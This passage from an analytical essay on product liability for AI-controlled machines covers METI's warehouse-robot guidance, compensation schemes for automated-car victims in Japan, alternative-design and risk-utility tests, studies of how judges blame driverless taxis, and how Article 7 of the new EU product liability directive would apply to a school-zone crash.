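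The shortage of accident data on these robots, which METI acknowledges, is worse at a single site. Suppose the warehouse used to have two transport injuries a year and has had one since the robots arrived, the one in dispute. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen, the robots must have operated long enough for one injury or fewer to be a 5% event at the old rate. If *m* is the number of injuries expected at that rate,

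e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 4.7

At two injuries a year, that takes about 2.4 years. A warehouse that started with fewer injuries would need longer.

It would also be hard to tell what caused the improvement. Warehouses that introduce robots often rearrange the floor and train their staff at the same time, so injuries may fall because of these precautions rather than the robot's design. Robots that work at night, when few people are around, will cause fewer injuries per hour even if they are no better designed.

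METI says a falling accident rate at the warehouse would count against finding a defect. It still thinks a court would probably find the robot that miscalculates its stopping distance defective, partly because the warehouse could hardly have guarded against that failure.

The briefing for the study group has a harder example, without an obvious bug. A robot that updates its own map works reliably for a long time, then drives into a closed door and wrecks it. The door was normally open, so the AI had marked the route as passable. METI's staff thought the circumstances suggested a defect, since the user could hardly have predicted or prevented the crash. But they would also count in the maker's favour a low accident rate and evidence that the failure was unlike any risk the maker knew about. They did not say how a court should weigh these points against the signs of a defect.

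### Paying victims without finding a defect

The choice between the two approaches would matter much less to victims if somebody always compensated them. Goto described three ways to arrange this for automated cars.

Japan's existing system makes the operator pay first. An injured person does not have to prove that the car was defective, and because the three defences are hard to establish, operators are in effect liable without fault. Compulsory insurance pays up to ¥30 million for a death. About 75% of vehicles also have voluntary insurance for injuries to others, or nearly 89% including mutual schemes, and 99.6% of those insurance policies have no limit. Insurers told the working group that keeping this system would leave victims no worse off than today. Some already sell an add-on that pays the victim even when the policyholder is not legally liable.

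The usual objection is that suing an owner who had no control over the driving seems unfair. Goto answered that insured owners would not pay damages themselves, and that their premiums should fall as accidents become rarer. The group's chair was less sure about a fully automated private car, whose owner might have no way to prevent an accident, and suggested that liability might discourage people from buying one.

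Another option is a public fund financed by manufacturers. Operators and manufacturers that met safety standards would not be liable, and victims would apply to the fund, much as people injured by vaccines do in Japan. A member named Nakahara saw an advantage in replacing a lawsuit with an administrative claim. But such funds usually cap their payments. Goto recalled a limit of about ¥40 million for a death under the vaccine scheme, so a family that had lost ¥80 million would recover about half of it. If an insured human driver had caused the death, the family would usually have recovered the full amount.

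Fujita suggests that if courts adopted the statistical approach, the government scheme that now compensates victims of hit-and-run and uninsured drivers could also cover people left without a claim, at the level of compulsory insurance. This would guarantee them some compensation, though often less than they would get from a fully insured driver.

Funds also raise questions of fairness. Takahashi, a member who had campaigned for compensation for crime victims, asked why people hurt by automated cars should receive full compensation when victims of crime and natural disasters do not. Another member, Sato, pointed out that manufacturers' accident rates differ, so equal contributions would make safer manufacturers subsidise the others, and that foreign manufacturers might not pay at all. The working group left the idea to further academic research.

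Under Goto's remaining option, the maker would have to pay unless it proved that the car had no defect. This gives the strongest incentive to the company best able to improve the car, but the outcome still depends on what "defect" means. Sato also warned that some makers carry no product liability insurance and might fight every claim, which would delay payment.

Full strict liability would avoid that argument. *Just Strict Liability*, an American law review article, defends it on moral grounds. It argues that people owe each other human care, so someone who delegates that care to a machine incapable of it wrongs anyone the machine injures, even if using the machine was reasonable and safer overall. Negligence would remain the rule for technology that only assists a driver. The theory explains why the 3 victims deserve payment despite the program's good record. It is less persuasive for the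 30 accidents that no driver could have avoided, where it could give the victim of a driverless car more compensation than the victim of a careful human driver.

Geistfeld objects to strict liability because of its cost. In an abstract reproduced by Robinette, he argues that a company's liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own health insurance already covers. Consumers then pay for both through higher prices, and may be worse off unless strict liability prevents enough accidents to justify the expense. The argument is weaker for road injuries in Japan, where the operator's insurance already pays for most of them, so holding the maker liable instead would mainly move the cost.

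Injured warehouse workers can also claim on Japan's workers' accident insurance, which covers medical treatment and some other losses without requiring a finding of defect. According to METI's briefing, it does not cover pain and suffering or fully replace earnings lost through lasting disability, so a worker may still need to sue the employer or the robot's maker.

### When the insurer asks the maker for the money

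The dispute about defects comes up again once the insurer has paid. Under Japanese law, the insurer takes over the operator's right to seek reimbursement from anyone else responsible for the accident. To recover from the manufacturer under the Product Liability Act, the insurer must show that the car was defective.

Suppose each of the 33 accidents costs ¥10 million and insurers pay for all of them. They pay ¥330 million, compared with ¥1 billion for the 100 accidents under human driving. They can recover ¥30 million from the manufacturer under the individual approach, for the 3 accidents a person would have avoided, but nothing under the statistical approach. The victims receive the same amount either way, so the approaches differ only in who bears about 9% of the cost.

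That 9% gives the manufacturer its reason to fix the program, but insurers may not find it worth pursuing. They do not know in advance which 3 of the 33 accidents involve a defect. If a technical investigation costs ¥1 million, examining all 33 accidents costs ¥33 million, more than the insurers could recover. The people who pay premiums would then keep bearing the cost, and the manufacturer would have no more incentive to fix the program than under the statistical approach.

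The working group expected such difficulties. Insurers may lack the technical information to prove a defect, and there may be no driver to interview. Yokota, who spoke for the insurers, proposed guidelines that would settle the obvious cases quickly and leave full investigations for the doubtful ones. For Level 3 cars, insurers and manufacturers were already arranging to share recorded data, and the group wanted the same for Level 4. Hatano, from the car manufacturers' association, thought these recordings could make the cause of an accident easier to find than with ordinary cars.

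Reimbursement matters less for a company that both makes and operates its taxis, because it would be claiming from itself. The company or its insurer pays the victim in any case, so the company already has a financial reason to improve the software. The problem is greatest when one firm sells cars that thousands of private owners insure.

In Germany, as in Britain, injured people can claim without first proving a defect. The vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries regardless of fault and must have insurance, so there too the insurer and the manufacturer can argue about the software in a later claim.

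### What Japan has done since

The working group chose not to replace the existing system immediately. It expected robotaxis in early 2026 and asked the government to clarify the operator's liability before they arrived. It also asked for a review of how product liability should treat faulty software and updates. In its list of follow-up tasks, the transport ministry gave the Consumer Affairs Agency a leading part in a wider review of product liability, starting in the 2024 financial year.

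The ministry then set up a panel on robotaxis, and its *Summary of the Robotaxi Liability Review* (2025) names Fujita as chair. The panel's *Report on Liability for Robotaxis* (2025), published on 30 April, discusses who counts as the operator when a taxi company and a separate licensed company run the service together. It also discusses how to interpret the defence that a car had no structural defect, the wording on which Fujita's problem depends.

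Better investigations would help under either approach. The existing accident committee for automated vehicles relies on voluntary cooperation, and in one inquiry it could not interview some of the people involved, including victims. The working group therefore recommended an independent body that would look for causes without assigning blame. In *Seven Immediate Measures for an Automated Driving Society*, the transport minister proposed considering the Japan Transport Safety Board for this work.

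The number of rare failures will rise as fleets grow. In its *Proposal for a Digital Mobility Nation by 2040* (June 2026), a government project team set a target of 10,000 automated service vehicles in operation by the 2030 financial year. The team wants several thousand of them to use end-to-end AI, in which a trained model handles the whole task from sensing to steering.

METI's April 2026 guidance does not choose between the approaches, because METI doubts that either can settle a case alone. Under the guidance, a court considering the warehouse robot would ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have prevented the accident.

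## Whether a better design was feasible

METI took this question from the ordinary law of product design. Susumu Hirano (2018), a law professor at Chuo University, explains in *AI Networks and Product Liability* that American courts developed it and that Japanese courts use it too. Hirano's example is a car without airbags. A passenger paralysed in a crash would propose the same car with airbags as the alternative design, and the court would decide whether leaving them out was unreasonable.

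### Weighing a change against its cost

American courts call this the risk-utility test. Let *C* be the extra cost of the alternative design, *U* the value of any usefulness lost by adopting it, and *H* the expected harm it would prevent, all per unit over the product's working life. Leaving the alternative out was unreasonable if

*C* + *U* < *H*

Suppose a second sensor would add $2,000 to the price of a warehouse robot, and the extra stops it triggers would cost the buyer $1,000 in lost work. The sensor would cut the robot's lifetime chance of injuring someone from 6% to 2%, and an average injury costs $100,000. *H* is then 4% of $100,000, or $4,000. That is more than the sensor's total cost of $3,000, so the robot without the sensor has a design defect. If the sensor only cut the chance of injury to 4%, *H* would be $2,000 and the maker could reasonably leave it out.

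Some versions of the test are harder to satisfy. Marchant and Bazzi quote a textbook by Keith Hylton in which the maker's design is defective only if its extra risk "far exceeds" its extra utility. A claimant who proved $4,000 against $3,000 might lose under that wording. The New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions describe the alternative as "practical, feasible, and safer overall". The Restatement does not require claimants to build a prototype, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*. *Predicting the Inevitable* (Reed, 2024) reports that states disagree about whether the claimant or the maker carries the burden of proof.

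Nobody can put exact figures on most of these quantities, so in practice a jury weighs them by judgement. Clune (2024) objects that the Restatement lets a judge end a case without a trial if the claimant has no adequate alternative design. This is a serious obstacle for someone injured by a trained model, because few claimants have the expertise or the access to propose a better design.

When a safer design requires only a software change, its cost per machine also depends on how many machines use it, because a program costs almost nothing to copy. A sensor, by contrast, costs roughly the same for every robot. A software change that takes $3 million to develop and test costs $30 per car in a fleet of 100,000, $1,000 per car in a fleet of 3,000, and $75,000 per robot for a maker that has sold only 40. A court could therefore expect a safety feature from a large taxi company that it would not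 expect from a small robot maker, even if the injuries were identical.

### What counts as an alternative

A lower speed is one of the easiest changes to propose for a driving program, because a programmer can write it as a rule. In Santa Monica, the car would probably have stopped before reaching the girl if it had approached at 15 mph instead of 17. Driving past a 300-foot queue at the lower speed takes 1.6 seconds longer, which barely reduces the car's usefulness.

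Waymo would do better to reply that it could not write a rule for that street alone. A car that slowed down wherever a child might be hidden would have to drive slowly past parked vehicles all over the city. Hirano makes a similar point about takeaway coffee. Cooler coffee would prevent burns, but customers who want it hot when they get home would lose what they were paying for.

A fallback stop is also fairly easy to describe. Hirano imagines a robot that malfunctions and hurts someone because it has no "kill switch", a device that shuts down an out-of-control machine. The claimant would propose the same robot with the switch. In the Tempe crash, the obvious alternative was to let the car brake hard in an emergency, which ordinary cars could already do. Uber could have replied that braking for false alarms would injure other people, but the parties would still have been arguing about a specific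 change.

It is harder to prove that better training data would have prevented a crash. Suppose the claimant argues that Uber should have used more pictures of people pushing bicycles. An expert would need to show that a model trained on those pictures would have recognised this woman on this road. Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can behave differently. The expert could train ten models on the new data and play the car's sensor recordings through each of them. If seven braked in time, the new data would more probably than not have prevented the crash, which meets the usual civil standard of proof. The expert would also have to check that those seven had not become worse at something else. Usually only the maker has the data and computers for such an experiment.

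An earlier version of the same software can be strong evidence that a better design was feasible. If last month's version would have stopped and this month's did not, stopping was clearly feasible. But the maker may have replaced the old version because the new one was safer overall. The claimant then needs to propose a design that combines the new version's improvements with the old version's behaviour in this situation, and perhaps nobody knew how to build one.

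Claimants can also point to a competitor's design. In lawsuits over Toyotas that allegedly accelerated by themselves, drivers argued that other makers had installed a system that let the brake pedal override the engine. Marchant and Bazzi report that the litigation settled for $1.5 billion. A maker can copy such a feature fairly easily, but a competitor's trained driving model is harder to copy because it depends on that company's sensors, maps and data. A competitor's use of a feature also does not prove that every product needs it. One court remarked that a bicycle is not defective just because some other bicycles have a light or a bell.

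The alternative design generally has to be for the same kind of product. Someone hurt in a Level 3 car could not win simply by arguing that the maker should have sold a Level 4 car.

### Hindsight

After an accident, an expert can nearly always think of a change that would have prevented it. Marchant and Bazzi imagine a car that drives through a red light because it mistakes a green balloon in the background for a green signal. They expect claimants to argue in such cases that a few more lines of code would have cost almost nothing.

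Finding a problem and testing the solution are expensive, even if writing the code is cheap. Suppose engineers list 1,000 rare situations before releasing their software. Handling each one would cost $200,000, and each has a 5% chance of causing a $1 million injury during the life of the fleet. The expected harm from each situation is $50,000, so none of the fixes is worth its cost, and fixing everything would cost $200 million to prevent $50 million of expected harm.

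The maker releases the software, and about 50 of the situations lead to injuries. In each of the 50 lawsuits, the claimant can compare a $200,000 fix with a $1 million injury, which makes the maker look reckless. But the claimant is then treating an injury that had a 5% chance of happening as if it had been certain. If courts accept this comparison every time, the maker pays $50 million in damages, which is still cheaper than fixing everything, so it leaves the software unchanged. In these cases the maker is in effect strictly liable.

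One safeguard is what Hirano calls a dual requirement. The claimant must identify an alternative design and then prove that failing to adopt it was unreasonable. Without the second step, hindsight would make most claims easy to win.

Courts can also limit the evidence to what was available when the product was sold. In *Branham v. Ford Motor Co* (2010), a jury awarded $31 million over a 2001 crash in a Ford Bronco built in 1986, but the South Carolina Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It required proof of a feasible alternative design and held that a jury should not judge the design using evidence from after Ford sold the vehicle.

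If a maker releases a patch two weeks after a crash, American federal courts generally do not accept the patch as proof of a defect, partly because makers might otherwise put off repairs. The courts may still admit it to show that the repair was feasible if the maker denies this.

A useful check for software would be whether the maker could have adopted the proposed change without knowing about this particular accident. "Slow down beside a queue outside a school at drop-off time" passes, but "ignore green balloons" does not. General measures are also easier to justify on cost, because each can address many rare situations. If a $2 million measure eliminated the danger in 200 of the 1,000 situations, it would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so the maker should have adopted it.

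### Patches that cause other accidents

A patch that would have prevented the claimant's accident can still make the product more dangerous. Suppose a car brakes hard when it calculates at least a 50% chance that a pedestrian will step out. After a crash, an expert proposes lowering the threshold to 20%. Over ten million miles, this change would prevent two pedestrian collisions that would each cost $400,000, but it would also cause 600 needless hard stops.

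| Needless stops that end in a rear-end collision | Extra collisions | Harm caused, at $30,000 each | Harm prevented | Is the patch safer overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 12 | $360,000 | $800,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 20 | 30 | $900,000 | $800,000 | No |

The result depends on how often other drivers fail to stop in time, which can't be learned from the pedestrian's accident. *H* in the inequality therefore has to be the net reduction in harm to everyone. The Restatement's official commentary takes this position, saying in a passage Hirano quotes that preventing the claimant's injury is not enough if the alternative would introduce "other dangers of equal or greater magnitude".

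Juries do not always accept such arguments. General Motors once sold pickups with fuel tanks on the sides, which made fires slightly more likely in side impacts. GM argued that the trucks were safer in rear impacts, and safer overall, than competitors with tanks at the back. According to Marchant and Bazzi, juries largely ignored this argument and considered only side impacts. One Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, although an appeal court later reversed the verdict.

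GM's argument about the extra danger in rear impacts counted directly against moving the tank to the back, but it hardly mattered if the claimant proposed a steel shield around the side tank, because the tank would have stayed where it was. Someone suing over a driving program can similarly propose a speed limit near schools instead of a retrained model. The speed limit may also have side effects, but they are easier to predict than the effects of retraining.

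### Other automated systems as the standard

As automated systems improve, a claimant will be able to point to more designs that have been shown to work. METI expects this to change the benchmark for both negligence and defects. For now, a business that replaces people with AI should compare the AI's work with that of a reasonable person. Once automated systems are common and society expects the more accurate ones, those systems may become the standard instead. A business that could choose among several systems might then be negligent if it picked a worse one.

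American courts might make this change sooner. Courts excluded Honda's evidence comparing the safety of its all-terrain vehicles with that of snowmobiles and motorcycles, because those were different kinds of product. Marchant and Bazzi infer that courts would compare a driverless car mainly with other driverless cars. The analogy is imperfect because a human-driven taxi does the same job as a driverless one, which makes it a closer substitute than a snowmobile is for an all-terrain vehicle.

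The choice of benchmark can reverse the result. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers injure 100 people, one driverless fleet injures 20 and another injures 10. The fleet that injures 20 people is five times as safe as human drivers but half as safe as its competitor. If a court compared the fleets only by these totals, every maker except the market leader would be selling a defective product, as Wagner objects.

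A test of alternative design largely avoids that result. The claimant would have to identify what the safer fleet does differently and show that the other maker could have done the same at acceptable cost when it released its software. METI's condition that better systems must first become common also prevents one exceptional company from setting the standard for everyone.

### METI's warehouse robot

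METI's fictitious robot weighs 300 kg, carries up to 500 kg and travels at up to 1.2 m/s, about walking pace. A logistics company has bought several to move pallets alongside its staff. The robots had operated safely for a long time before the accidents.

The robot has one set of functions for preventing collisions and another for moving efficiently. The safety functions include laser scanners, speed control, brakes, alarms and an emergency stop button. The scanners monitor a protective field around the robot, which stops if something enters it. The robot adjusts the size of this field based on factors such as its speed, direction and stopping distance. It navigates by mapping its surroundings while working out its own position. Cameras and image recognition distinguish people from objects so that the robot can slow down early when someone approaches. The protective stop is a backup in case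 image recognition misses a person.

A robot that slows down early can stop in a much shorter distance. Suppose a loaded robot brakes at 0.8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. It needs about 1.3 metres to stop from full speed, but only 0.3 metres if it has already slowed to 0.5 m/s.

To the accident record and the forklift comparison, METI adds the factors that Japanese courts weigh for ordinary industrial machines:

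- The robot is useful because it moves heavy loads quickly, and so many sensors that it kept stopping would defeat its purpose.
- Workers can see that it might hit them, but not when it is likely to behave unexpectedly, so the maker has to explain this.
- Extra sensors can make it safer, but the right design and its cost depend on where the buyer will use it.
- The buyer controls the layout of the warehouse and trains the staff, who can be expected to react sensibly to the robots.
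- The maker should use the safety technology that was normal when it delivered the robot.

METI gives particular weight to differences between sites. Under Japanese law, employers must try to assess and reduce the risks of their equipment. The robot's buyer does this before using it, which may mean limiting its speed or ordering extra features.

METI's main criterion is therefore whether a reasonable alternative design could have avoided the accident, given the actual site and the robot's weight, speed and stopping distance. Courts should consider a broad range of alternatives for accidents in ordinary use, and expect some protection against foreseeable misuse. They should be reluctant to find a design defect when the way the buyer ran the site caused the accident. They are also unlikely to accept an alternative that costs far more than the design the buyer and maker agreed on.

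### The three collisions

| | Bug in the stopping distance | Dirty sensors | Worker carrying a stepladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident rate | A fall since the robots arrived counts against a defect | Same comparison | Same comparison |
| Forklift driver | Might have stopped in time, which suggests a defect | Hardly comparable | Probably could not have avoided the collision, which counts against a defect |
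| Alternative design | The same robot without the bug | A system that detects dirty sensors and warns the user | Better image recognition, though unusual shapes are hard to recognise |
| Design defect? | Very likely | Unlikely if the robot had such a system | Unlikely |

In the first collision, the robot miscalculates its stopping distance and brakes too late for a worker walking into its path. METI says only that the bug appears under certain conditions. Suppose the bug makes a loaded robot calculate as if it were empty, and an empty robot can brake at 1.5 m/s². The robot then calculates that it will stop in 0.84 metres. Fully loaded, it weighs 800 kg and is still moving at about 0.8 m/s after covering that distance.

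METI thinks a court would very likely find a design defect here, because the protective stop is basic to the robot's safety, a version without the bug was possible, and the warehouse could hardly have prepared for this failure. For that last reason, METI does not think the employer would have breached its duty to keep its staff safe. The feasibility criterion adds little in this case. The better design is the one the maker meant to build, so a test of the maker's intent would give the same answer.

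In the second collision, dirty sensors make the robot warn and brake late. The maker had explained the risk and how to clean the machine, but METI regards neglected cleaning as foreseeable misuse. A court would therefore ask whether the robot could detect the loss of sensitivity and warn someone. If it could, METI thinks the court would probably require nothing more. Additional sensors or cameras might have prevented the collision, but they might also have raised the price well above what the buyer had agreed to pay. The employer may be liable to the worker instead.

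METI does not say what should happen if the robot had no such warning system. By METI's reasoning, the claimant would then have a good case, because dirt is an ordinary hazard in a warehouse and a maker that tells customers about the danger has foreseen it.

In the third collision, a worker is carrying the stepladder to deal with a temporary problem. The image recognition fails to detect the worker, so the robot neither warns nor slows down. When the worker suddenly steps in front of it, the protective stop works, but the robot is already too close to avoid hitting the worker.

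Since METI does not regard the missed detection as a bug, it asks whether the maker took reasonable steps to improve the system's accuracy and tested it in conditions close to real use. It considers a design defect unlikely because unusual shapes are hard to recognise and the system had the protective stop as a backup. The maker had also told the warehouse that unusual outlines reduced accuracy. The warehouse could have avoided moving such objects near the robots or switched the robots off while staff fixed the problem.

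That conclusion assumes that the alternative design is a better image recogniser. The worker's lawyer could instead propose that the robot slow down for any moving object it cannot identify. In a warehouse, such an object is likely to be a person or something a person is moving. If the worker stepped out one metre ahead, the loaded robot in the earlier example would hit them at about 0.6 m/s if it had been travelling at full speed, but would stop in time if it had been travelling at 0.5 m/s. The rule needs no advance in image recognition. The robots would lose time by slowing down for harmless objects, but the maker could measure that loss in a working warehouse. If the loss was small, the third case would be much closer than METI suggests.

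### The limits of METI's criterion

The three cases show why METI needed another criterion. A court cannot use the warehouse's accident rate to distinguish between them, because the rate is the same whichever collision is in dispute. The forklift comparison separates the first case from the third but does not help with the second. Asking about alternative designs gives the court something definite to examine in all three.

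This test can also be applied before much accident data exists, and it gives the maker a reason to look for affordable improvements even if its robots are already safer than forklifts. But a court still has to decide how much lost efficiency is acceptable. Detailed industrial standards can help the court decide, though METI treats them as a provisional guide and would not make them decisive.

A product can also injure someone through a danger that no feasible design would remove. Hirano describes a 2005 Tokyo High Court case about food poisoning from a fish dish. The supplier argued that no quick and simple test for the toxin existed anywhere in the world. The court refused to apply the development risk defence, because it covers only defects that nobody could have recognised. A robot maker that knows its image recognition misses unusual shapes could not easily use the defence either, so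 it would have to persuade the court that the robot was not defective. If the court treated the lack of a better design as conclusive, the maker would win even if the robot was too dangerous to use near people. The court could avoid this by treating limits on where the robot works, or not selling it for that use, as an alternative.

The guidance also relies heavily on what the maker and buyer agreed. This makes sense if the buyer understands its site and can choose between a slower robot, more sensors and a separate lane. But the injured worker had no part in that agreement, and bears part of the risk when the buyer saves money by choosing a cheaper design. The buyer's duty as an employer to protect its staff reduces this problem, but a small warehouse may lack the expertise to assess a robot properly, and the maker may know much more about how it fails.

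METI applies similar reasoning to complacency. The Japanese author Mitsumi Kubota has argued that drivers with automatic emergency braking may pay less attention, and that courts should allow for this when deciding how safe the car must be. METI thinks this matters less in warehouses because the user is a business that has to be more careful about workplace safety.

These assumptions do not hold for every robot, and METI says its analysis does not cover all software-controlled machines. The warehouse is closed to the public, one company manages it, and the people inside follow that company's instructions. If a robot works in a more open place, its maker has to allow for children, older people and unexpected changes in the surroundings. If the owner cannot be relied on to maintain the robot, the maker has to account for that in the design and the warnings.

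A Japanese court could rely less on alternative designs in a driverless car accident than in METI's warehouse example, because other evidence may be better. METI expects accident rates and comparisons with a reasonable person to be easier to use when a machine resembles one that people have traditionally operated. Compliance with safety rules may also carry more weight where detailed rules exist. Both points apply to driverless cars.

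The appropriate safety standard is harder to identify for a delivery robot on a pavement, because the robot has no close human-operated equivalent and the pedestrians around it have had no training and have not agreed to any specification. METI says that a robot in such a setting may need "a more general level of safety", but it does not say how a court should determine that level.

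## What the public may expect, and software that changes after sale

One way to set that level is to ask how much safety pedestrians are entitled to expect. European law defines every defect this way, and many American states apply a similar test. The claimant does not have to propose a better design, and the court does not have to compare the machine with a human operator such as a forklift driver. The court must still decide what pedestrians may expect from a machine that most of them have never encountered.

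### The test in America and Europe

The American consumer expectations test works well when a rung snaps on a new ladder, because every juror knows that rungs should hold. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to such cases. A wheel of the claimant's Camaro had broken loose in a collision and pushed the car's floor into her ankles. The court held that people do not know from everyday experience how a car's frame should perform in such a crash, so the jury should have weighed the design's risks against its benefits. It also held that experts may not tell a jury what ordinary consumers expect.

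Driving software is far more complicated than a Camaro's frame, but its behaviour in traffic is familiar. Anyone can say that a car should stop at a red light, whatever is driving it. The test could suit a driverless car that ran a red light, but give no clear answer about one that braked from 17 to 6 mph before hitting a child who had been out of sight. Mondaq's *Autonomous vehicles driverless does not mean liability less* reports that claimants' lawyers are beginning to call automated vehicles defective when the vehicles do not operate as a reasonable consumer would expect.

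The European standard is the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", and the word "entitled" makes this a legal judgement rather than a factual question about what people expect. The directive's preamble calls for an objective analysis of the safety that the public at large may expect, so a judge does not need a survey, and the victim's own hopes or fears don't matter. This wording also covers bystanders more naturally than a test based on what consumers expect, but the judge must still decide how much safety is enough.

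### Three possible expectations

There are at least three plausible answers to what people may expect of a driverless car, and they lead to different results in the Santa Monica crash. If people may expect such a car never to hit anyone, the car was defective, and so is every driverless car that hits someone, even when nobody could have avoided the collision. If they may expect it to drive as well as a person, the court has to go back to reference drivers or accident rates, and the expectation test adds little. If they have no definite expectation, a claimant who has to prove one will lose.

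Expectations can also rise or fall over time. People come to expect more safety when a fleet goes years without a serious crash, so the same collision might reveal a defect in 2030 but not in 2026. Conversely, if one company's cars were notorious for driving into floodwater, the company could argue under a purely factual test that nobody had expected anything better. The European wording rules out that argument because people can be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect.

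### How people judge driverless cars in experiments

Most of the evidence suggests that people want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which matching human safety was far from enough to make automated driving acceptable. It also cites Shariff and colleagues, who attributed this demand partly to distrust of algorithms and to stronger outrage when a machine causes the harm. Public attitudes vary, however, and Hulse and colleagues found in 2018 that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did.

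Judges react similarly. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 967 judges, nearly all of them American, a short case about a taxi that hit a pedestrian. Half read that a person was driving, and half read that the taxi was driving itself. In both versions, glare from a mirrored building had misled the driver's eyes or the taxi's sensors. The judges also read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

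In the first study, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had just glanced at her phone, and 531 judges had to divide the fault between her and the taxi. In the second, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and 436 other judges had to set damages for pain and suffering; 339 of them gave a figure.

| Result | Driverless taxi | Human-driven taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault given to the taxi | 52% | 43% |
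| Judges who gave the taxi at least half the fault | 67% | 51% |
| Average damages | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median damages | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 9 | 21 |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 23 | 15 |

The difference in fault is about 0.37 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Because the pedestrian could recover money only if the taxi bore at least half the fault, an extra 16% of judges would have given her something when the taxi was driverless. Median damages were equal, but the averages differed because more judges made very large awards against the driverless taxi and fewer awarded nothing. The difference in average damages was concentrated among Republican judges, who awarded $365,000 against the driverless taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one, while Democrats awarded $430,000 and $409,000.

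Rachlinski and Wistrich attribute both results to bias, though they accept that the judges may have had a good reason for the first. Engineers have months to plan for glare, while a person dazzled by it is unlucky for a moment. The second result is harder to defend, because the injury was the same and nobody disputed liability. On average, however, the judges still assigned nearly half the fault to a pedestrian who had been looking at her phone, so they were not demanding perfection.

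Whether people blame a machine more or less than a human can depend on how the two are compared. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) contrasts two earlier findings. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation they tested.

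People may blame a driverless car for an accident that someone else caused. According to *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, they focus on the occupant's lack of control. They imagine that a human driver would have avoided the crash, and conclude that the technology prevented this. They hold the car's maker more liable than they would hold the driver or maker of a conventional car in the same position. People who distrust automated vehicles are more likely to reason this way.

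A court that used such reactions as its standard could find a car defective because another driver ran into it. In the study of judges, 60% of judges gave at least half the fault to a human driver named Bonnie and 43% to one named Brad. No court would conclude from this that women owe pedestrians a higher standard of driving, and courts should be equally careful about turning first reactions to machines into law.

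Cho and colleagues designed a better experiment to separate prejudice from a reasonable belief that machines can do more. Their study, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2026), had 6,200 participants in South Korea. They varied whether the driverless car had advanced safety technology, such as an infrared camera for night driving, and whether it could predict and avoid accidents better than a person. If people are stricter only with the more capable cars, they are responding to what the car could have done, but if they are equally strict with a car that has no special abilities, prejudice is the more likely explanation.

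### Article 7 applied to one accident

Beyond the phrase "entitled to expect", Article 7 of the European Union directive gives the judge a list of nine circumstances to consider. Suppose the Santa Monica crash happened in a European city in March 2027, at the same speeds and distances, and the taxi company had built the car and put it into service that January. The company would count as a manufacturer under the directive, which includes companies that make products for their own use.

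| Circumstance in article 7(2) | In this accident |
|---|---|
| (a) Presentation, design and instructions | Advertising that called the cars safer than human drivers would support a higher standard. A warning in the taxi app would never have reached the girl. |
| (b) Reasonably foreseeable use | Passing a school at drop-off time is ordinary use for a taxi, and children running into the road are a familiar danger there. |
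| (c) Any ability to learn or gain features after sale | If retraining in February made the cars pass queues faster, that change counts. |
| (d) Effect of other products used with it | If the car relied on another company's map, a mistake about where the school zone ended could matter. |
| (e) The relevant moment | The company still controls the software in March, so the court can look beyond the car's condition in January. |
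| (f) Safety requirements, including cybersecurity | Breaking a safety rule about pedestrians would count heavily against the car. Obeying every rule would help the company without deciding the case. |
| (g) Recalls and other safety interventions | The court could consider a decision after the crash to make the cars slow down near schools. |
| (h) Needs of the intended users | This adds little, because the girl was a bystander. It would matter if the company ran taxis for schoolchildren. |
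| (i) Failure of a product whose purpose is to prevent damage | A taxi's purpose is transport, but an automatic emergency brake exists to prevent collisions. |

Article 7 does not rank these circumstances, so two judges could agree on each one and still disagree about whether the car was defective. The girl's lawyer would probably rely most on the second, because a company that sends taxis past schools can foresee that a child will run into the road. The company would point to the safety rules it had followed and to how hard the car braked.

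The company also has a defence under article 11 if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. That defence would not help here, because a speed limit of 25 mph permits a car to pass a school at 17 mph but does not require it to. It would apply if the law had prescribed the dangerous behaviour.

American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of a defect. A European court may take a later recall or repair into account, although the directive does not specify how much weight to give it. A company that slowed its cars near schools the day after the crash might be admitting a problem or only acting cautiously while it investigated.

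The last circumstance comes close to the "perfection tax" that worries Geistfeld. If the court treats the emergency brake as a product in its own right, every collision is a failure to fulfil its purpose, even when the brake works but has too little distance to stop the car. The wording better suits a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire. But the failure is only one circumstance among several, so a brake that cut the impact speed from 17 to 6 mph could still be as safe as the public may expect.

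### Later and better versions

Suppose the company releases software in June 2027 that passes school queues at 12 mph. Under article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one, including an update, is already on the market or arrives later. So the June version does not by itself prove that the March version was defective. The same rule protects a company whose competitor already has a safer car, as Wagner thought the law should.

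Because of the word "sole", article 7(3) rules out only an argument based entirely on the improvement. The girl's lawyer could still use the June version to show that driving at 12 mph was practical, and combine it with evidence that careful drivers slow down on that street.

The rule also has to fit with another part of the directive, which holds makers responsible for failing to supply updates "necessary to maintain safety". An update is necessary in this sense if it brings a dangerous car up to the expected level of safety, but not if it improves a car that was already acceptable. The court therefore has to decide how safe the March version should have been before it can tell which kind of update the company released in June.

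### When the new rules begin to apply

As of 5 December 2026, the new rules do not yet apply. Member states must have national laws in force by 9 December, and those laws will cover products that makers place on the market or put into service after 8 December. The original text said "after 9 December", which a correction published in May 2026 changed. Under the original wording, a product that went on sale on 9 December would have fallen under neither the new rules nor the old directive, which covers only products from before that date.

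If a state misses the deadline, an injured person has to rely on existing national law, because a directive does not normally impose obligations directly on a private company. The courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. States cannot make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it.

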